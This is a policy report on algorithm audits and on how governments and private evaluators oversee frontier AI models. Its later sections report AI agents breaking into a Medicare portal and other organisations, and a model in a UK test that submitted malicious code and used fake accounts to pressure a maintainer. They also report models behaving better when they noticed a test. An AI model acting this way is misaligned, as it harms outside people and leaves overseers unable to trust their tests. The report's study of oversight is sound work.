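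Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a more ambitious plan for middle-sized countries to build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. The plan would work only if they agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing power. Even then, they would start mostly from American and Chinese models. To build their own successors to those models, they would need to buy large numbers of advanced chips, whose export the United States already restricts.

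## What algorithm audits have found and changed

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. From 2013, a program trained on earlier cases gave each application a risk score, which the authority used to choose some of the people it investigated. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so two parents with the same income and childcare bills could get different scores. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but could not see what had produced the scores.

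The program caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, the authority could demand a full year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

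A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the scandal without auditing the program. The Dutch privacy regulator ruled in July 2020 that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned the following January. An auditor with a list of the program's inputs could have seen the problem years earlier. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the same regulator's warning that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate.

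### New York's impact ratio

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the city's Local Law 144. Under the law, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

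The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The law requires this ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,500 | 120 | 8% | 1 |
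| Women | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% | 0.85 |
| Sex not stated | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | Not calculated |

The ratio for women is 6.8 divided by 8, or 0.85. The program looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the auditor left out the 500 people who did not state their sex, which the law allows if the audit reports how many there were. If all 500 were women, the program passed only 80 of 1,500 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 500 were men, women passed at a slightly higher rate than men.

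In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated that 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else.

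Even taking the ratios at face value, 53% of the audits contained at least one below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, none from sex alone. A ratio below 0.8 does not violate Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

The ratio can also miss discrimination in how employers use a tool. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could interview almost no women even if men and women are equally likely to score above the median.

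Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same software. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women at a large employer, and 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women at a small one. Women's selection rate is 95% of men's in the pooled data, but only 50% at the small employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

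If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

### How employers could decide the law did not apply

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for audits in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each site. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Employers may also have emailed some notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen.

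The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because its wording leaves a lot to them. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. The city's rules say that it does so in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's.

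Suppose two employers rent the same program to score job applicants. The first counts the score as 60% of the decision and an interview as 40%, so it needs an audit. The second counts them equally, so the score doesn't outweigh the interview and no audit is needed unless the score can override a manager's decision. Applicants cannot see these weights, and an employer can avoid an audit by changing them on paper without changing how its recruiters behave.

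When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit and stated that its tool was not covered. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, exempted itself or does not use such a tool.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 might lead to a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

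Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had stopped using AI hiring tools because of the city's law, even though nobody was enforcing it. That protects applicants from a biased program but does not guarantee fairer treatment, since no law requires an audit of the recruiter who reads the applications instead.

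### What the state auditor found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

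The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline posing as applicants, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a perfect helpline would have produced few complaints, because most applicants do not know that a program rejected them.

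The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted its results properly. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

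The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right place, train its staff and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it would not study why people rarely complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the second reason is weak because it had hardly looked for any.

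Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings. They also report the Comptroller's view that the department may investigate without a complaint, whereas *Null Compliance* says the law does not allow this. The Comptroller seems to be right, since the department had already checked 32 companies that researchers, not complainants, had identified.

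Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement would help with audits that are late, missing or badly done, but an employer could still change its weights to avoid the law.

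The city has similar trouble keeping track of its own software. A follow-up audit of the city government's use of AI criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, August 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list included a record number of tools.

### The Dutch public auditor

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and reports to parliament, chooses which algorithms to inspect without waiting for an agency to decide that a law applies. Ministries have to give it the information it needs. Its first study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), found that the government algorithms it examined "were not black boxes" and could be analysed. The government had no common set of requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one after consulting the organisations that used them.

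For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against requirements for governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. Only three passed. The Court deliberately chose algorithms that affected many people or carried high risks, so this failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

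The three that passed judged whether people were medically fit to drive, matched traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers and checked benefit payments. The failures included:

- **Police:** a system that predicts where and when crime is likely, which nobody had checked for bias.
- **Passport photographs:** the identity agency could not independently verify that an algorithm from an outside supplier judged the quality of photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.
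- **Migration:** the directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.
- **Housing benefit:** the department that had run the childcare benefits did not have adequate control over its IT systems.

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a problem that an impact ratio could not have revealed. An employee with unauthorised access might be able to alter a family's benefits.

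After the audit, Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister responsible for digital policy, promised to discuss the findings with each organisation and report back to parliament within months (van Huffelen, 2022). But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The Court could not order either organisation to change anything.

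It can, however, carry out further audits. By 2025 it was examining three algorithms in its annual audit of government, as it had in earlier years, according to a letter from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025). It inspected the police again for its May 2026 report, this time examining the iTrechter algorithm. It has also surveyed the use of AI at 70 government organisations, reasoning that nobody can manage the risks of systems they do not know about.

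The Court warned against simply turning algorithms off. After the agency that pays state pensions stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube, TikTok and Amazon, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, which include handling users' complaints, explaining how it recommends content, and assessing the risks its service creates for elections or children.

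The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act bars firms that have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. A firm can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The platform must let auditors see all relevant data, enter its premises and question its staff.

Auditors judge compliance with each duty separately. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion may mean one serious failure or several. The company then has a month to explain what it will change, or why it will not follow a recommendation. It later publishes the audit without confidential details.

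The first reports came out in November 2024 and the second round a year later. In both rounds, auditors passed the largest platforms on most of their duties but failed them on some. Auditors gave several platforms, including X, negative opinions in the first round, which suggests that being paid by a platform does not stop auditors from criticising it. The harder problem is the lack of standards. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but the Act does not specify how much risk to teenagers is too much. Auditors therefore relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks that the companies supplied. Some also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission, which supervises these platforms, was already investigating.

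The Commission has more power to force changes because it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the Act was €120 million, against X in December 2025, for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. Audits did not prompt that case, which the Commission opened in December 2023, almost a year before anyone published one, but they may help future cases.

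The Act gives researchers a separate route to data. They can ask for public information, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project has to concern a systemic risk in the EU. For example, a psychologist could ask how often a platform recommended videos about self-harm to teenagers.

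Researchers can ask questions that neither the platform nor its auditor would have chosen, and they do not depend on the platform for their next contract. But a platform can object that a data request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator then decides. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too hard for researchers to get.

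### Why some audits changed more than others

The table compares the three kinds of audit on the features that seem to matter most.

| | New York hiring audits | Dutch Court of Audit | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The Court acts on its own authority | The platform |
| What the auditor can see | What the employer and software vendor provide | The information it requests from government | All relevant data and premises |
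| Standard | An exact formula with no minimum score | Requirements written before the audit | Legal duties, some of them vague |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Report to parliament | Report without confidential details |
| After a bad result | No penalty under Local Law 144 | Ministers answer to parliament | The platform must respond, and the Commission may investigate |

Access determines which faults an auditor can find. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes seven levels of access, from reviewing how a company works to seeing everything about the model. It places recruitment at level three, where the auditor can enter data and see the tool's answers. The auditor needs level-four access to also compare those answers with what happened later. A level-three auditor can therefore calculate an impact ratio but cannot tell whether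 the people a tool rejected would have been good employees.

New York's auditors often can't get all the data they need, because the vendor holds the training data and the law places no duties on vendors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Independence alone seems less decisive. Auditors have given failing results to the platforms that pay them, while New York's department, which no employer pays, missed nearly every problem. But independence matters more when the standard is loose. Gerchick and colleagues describe one hiring auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

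Publishing audits helps only if people can find and compare them. New York has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them on one public page.

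The audits differ most in what happens after a bad result. In New York, no one has to investigate a low impact ratio, whereas a Dutch minister must respond publicly to the Netherlands Court of Audit and may be audited by it again. Even so, the Court, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, can only recommend changes.

Other American states have not copied New York's approach, which only measures discriminatory effects. Illinois has banned the use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut will require employers to tell people about AI tools used in such decisions from October 2027 but will not require audits. Its courts may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools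 and keep the results.

### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will cover many of the same decisions. Its high-risk rules apply to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or public benefits, among other uses. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, and build systems that log their operation and that a person can oversee. Public bodies will also have to assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system.

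These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

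The Act avoids New York's worst loophole, because a program that scores job applicants counts as high-risk however much weight the employer gives the score. A developer may decide that its system is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but the developer must document its reasons for regulators and cannot use this exception if the system profiles people, as applicant-scoring programs do. Regulators will be able to demand documents and data, and in some cases source code, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

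However, the Act does not require an outside audit of most of these systems. A company that sells hiring software will usually assess its own compliance, so oversight depends largely on whether national regulators have the staff to check those assessments. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

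Simple programs may also fall outside the Act, because it does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, used such a program. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight, even if they had worked for only part of the year, and then claimed that they had been overpaid benefits. The government unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people for debts calculated this way.

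## How governments now oversee general-purpose models

Anyone can test an open-weight model. Government institutes in London and Washington tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, but neither government could have withdrawn it. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June when it took its two best models offline within hours of the US government intervening. But outsiders can examine a closed model closely only if the company agrees or a law compels it. The strongest models are closed, so public oversight depends on which governments have access and what they can do about a bad result.

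Shneiderman divided oversight into reviewing plans, monitoring systems in use and investigating failures. No government yet does all three for general-purpose models.

### The American framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence. The order directs officials to develop a classified method of measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners" that the government helps select.

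This pre-release review is narrow. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the review does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless that model also has strong hacking ability. The order does not specify what officials should do if they find a danger, and it does not give them access to the model after release.

Testing before release predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The order moves the lead role to the Treasury and the security agencies, which only have to consult the Commerce Department.

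The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. But Conner's October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The risk of suddenly losing its best product gives a company a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

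Conner seems right about the pressure on companies, but an ordinary licence would protect them more. A restaurant owner, for example, can read the hygiene rules before opening and appeal if an inspector closes the kitchen. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June withdrawal followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, so nobody could tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

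AI developers and the public still cannot check the rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article lists basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether a developer can still share a model with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about the framework.

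There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but this does not justify hiding the developers' obligations or the consequences of failing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. A mandatory system would need an act of Congress, and Congress would have to debate at least some of the rules in public.

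### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the broadest legal powers. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

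The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so they still do most of the review before release themselves.

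Open models get only a limited exemption. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers must supply to the AI Office and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so Moonshot would have to do the same safety work as OpenAI on a very large model.

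The Commission has less control after release. It could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but people would keep their copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

The first test of these powers concerns closed models. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their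 models.

Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, so it may not cover either set of break-ins, which happened during tests. Stanciuc reports an argument that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission's powers will be weakest during testing, which is dangerous because developers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. A model that escapes then may be more harmful than the one customers eventually use.

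### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

The UK's AI Security Institute has experience testing models but little power over their developers. The government set it up in 2023 as part of a ministry, and no statute gives it the right to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers give it access by agreement and get expert testing and some credibility in return, while the institute learns about models that the public cannot yet use. It can publish a worrying result, but only the developer or another part of government can act on it.

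The institute could therefore lose early access to closed American models if the American framework limits sharing with foreign governments. After the June withdrawal, British officials began assessing how losing access to the best American models would affect the economy and defences against cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

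### California and New York

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Neither the American framework nor most product testing would reveal these risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

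New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires an outside audit or approves models before release.

Congress could override both laws. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily block some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. He also summarises criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a stronger version of SB 53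 than the one California passed, and accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

The table sets the public arrangements against Shneiderman's three tasks.

| | Review before release | Monitoring in use | Investigation after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Government tests hacking ability, if the developer agrees | No public provision | No public provision |
| European Commission | Developer assesses the risks; no approval needed | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Can investigate and fine, but its reach over tests is disputed |
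| UK institute | Tests models by agreement | Can retest models | No right to a company's records |
| California | Developer publishes a plan and a report | Receives summaries of internal risks | Receives incident reports; can sue |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer publishes a plan | A new office oversees developers | Receives incident reports; can sue |

The biggest gap is in the middle column. No public body has inspectors working inside AI companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks, with a legal right to see what is happening. None has the job of investigating every serious AI accident and publishing the evidence, as the NTSB does for air crashes. The Commission comes closest, but it investigates whether a company broke the AI Act, not what caused an accident.

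### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the arrangements in the table would clearly have got a prompt warning to Australia. Californian law defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in with minor effects would probably not count. Even if it did, the report would go to Californian officials. The EU's code of practice asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. Under either arrangement, a government on another continent would depend on someone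 passing the report on.

Ordinary data-protection laws do not fill the gap well, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and it cannot report one it has not noticed. In this case the developer of the agent was better placed to know. A rule requiring developers to tell the victim as soon as they discover such an incident would be simple and would not require a new agency, though it would not help if the developer also failed to notice.

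Under aviation's procedure for international accidents, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it has a right to take part. If a similar agreement covered AI, Australian investigators could have led the Medicare inquiry with American officials helping them get OpenAI's records. Without one, Australia depends on its own laws and on what the company chooses to disclose.

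### The attack during a British test

The second case began in July, when an oversight body, the UK institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found that no harm resulted.

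The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate inquiries. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often judged that attacking would be harmful. So mistaking the maintainer for part of the simulation cannot fully explain its behaviour.

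Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two inquiries disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, passing a pre-release test is weak evidence of how it will behave at work. Someone would have to watch it in ordinary use to find out.

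Both inquiries were unusually open, and together they exposed a disagreement that a single inquiry might have hidden. But the institute was investigating its own test and might prefer to blame the model, while Anthropic was investigating its own model and might prefer to blame the open internet connection. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

Anthropic's changing account of its other incidents is a better reason for wanting a separate investigator. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the break-ins by Claude, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which are much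 harder to fix than a misconfiguration.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Private evaluators do some of the oversight work that public bodies do not. A recent example is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argued in the report that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It supported this conclusion with several claims, including that its models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any damage.

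Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but could not inspect the company's systems to check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

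METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's training and safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

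This conclusion is much less comforting than "low risk" implies. If the models are safe mostly because they are limited, that reason for reassurance will disappear as they improve, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July. METR could not compel the company to produce better evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already found that an earlier risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

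Access has improved since then. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that from 15 October six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. By comparison, for the review of Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) published in September, the evaluators had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

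The closer access soon revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, though it considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

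Readers still have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers move faster, which would not apply to sharing them with a public inspector. METR did have the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

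In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

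Gyges is right about authority, but preparing for outside review has already led Anthropic to check its records better. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by Claude. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

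### David Sacks, Dario Amodei and an "AI DMV"

In August, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of a regulatory agency for AI, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. According to Kahn, his main objections are that models would wait a long time for approval, China would not accept the same constraints, and control over a powerful technology would become too centralised. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wants rules that it can afford to follow but its competitors cannot.

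Sacks's concern about queues is realistic. Suppose developers submit 60 models a year and each takes one team four weeks to examine. Five teams could handle them all. Four teams could examine only 52, so after two years 16 models would be waiting and a new one would wait almost four months for its turn. That is longer than the best open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting weaker models and setting a deadline after which a developer could go ahead. But a deadline would also let an understaffed agency pass models it had not examined.

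The objection about power is harder to dismiss. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration. The June withdrawal gives this warning some support, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when officials acted against it. Anthropic's leaked bill also shows that companies will try to write the rules that bind them, though not that they will succeed.

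Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain. He says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with low revenue or less capable models. He thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running models takes so much computing power, though he does not expect AI to end up with one or a few companies. He wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights.

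Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that most people support licensing drivers. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, since a labelling rule does not delay a release for months. The restaurant comparison is also imperfect, because closing one of a handful of frontier developers would change the whole market, while closing one unsafe kitchen would not.

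The best argument for an agency is that, without one, officials restricted two companies' models within a month, using export law and informal pressure, and then kept their new framework secret. An agency created by statute would have to work within limits set by Congress, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. If Sacks is mainly worried about officials having too much discretion, the present arrangement should worry him more than a published rulebook. But this argument works only if the agency replaces the informal pressure, because otherwise developers would face both.

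### Licensed private auditors

A government could also license private auditors and require developers to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Legislators would decide what level of risk was acceptable, the auditors would compete to find good ways of checking it, and the government would withdraw the licence of any auditor that did this badly. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits.

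Licensing would solve one of METR's problems, because a company could not end the arrangement and go unaudited. It would also let a government draw on specialists who are hard to hire at civil service salaries. But if developers choose their own auditor, the most lenient one may win the most business. The regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that auditors could not win business by pleasing the companies they audit.

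Someone would still have to check the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the private firms that audit listed companies. An AI equivalent could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the Comptroller did with New York's hiring audits.

If a model caused an accident after a licensed auditor had passed it, a separate body would still need to investigate, with a right to the developer's records and the power to publish its findings.
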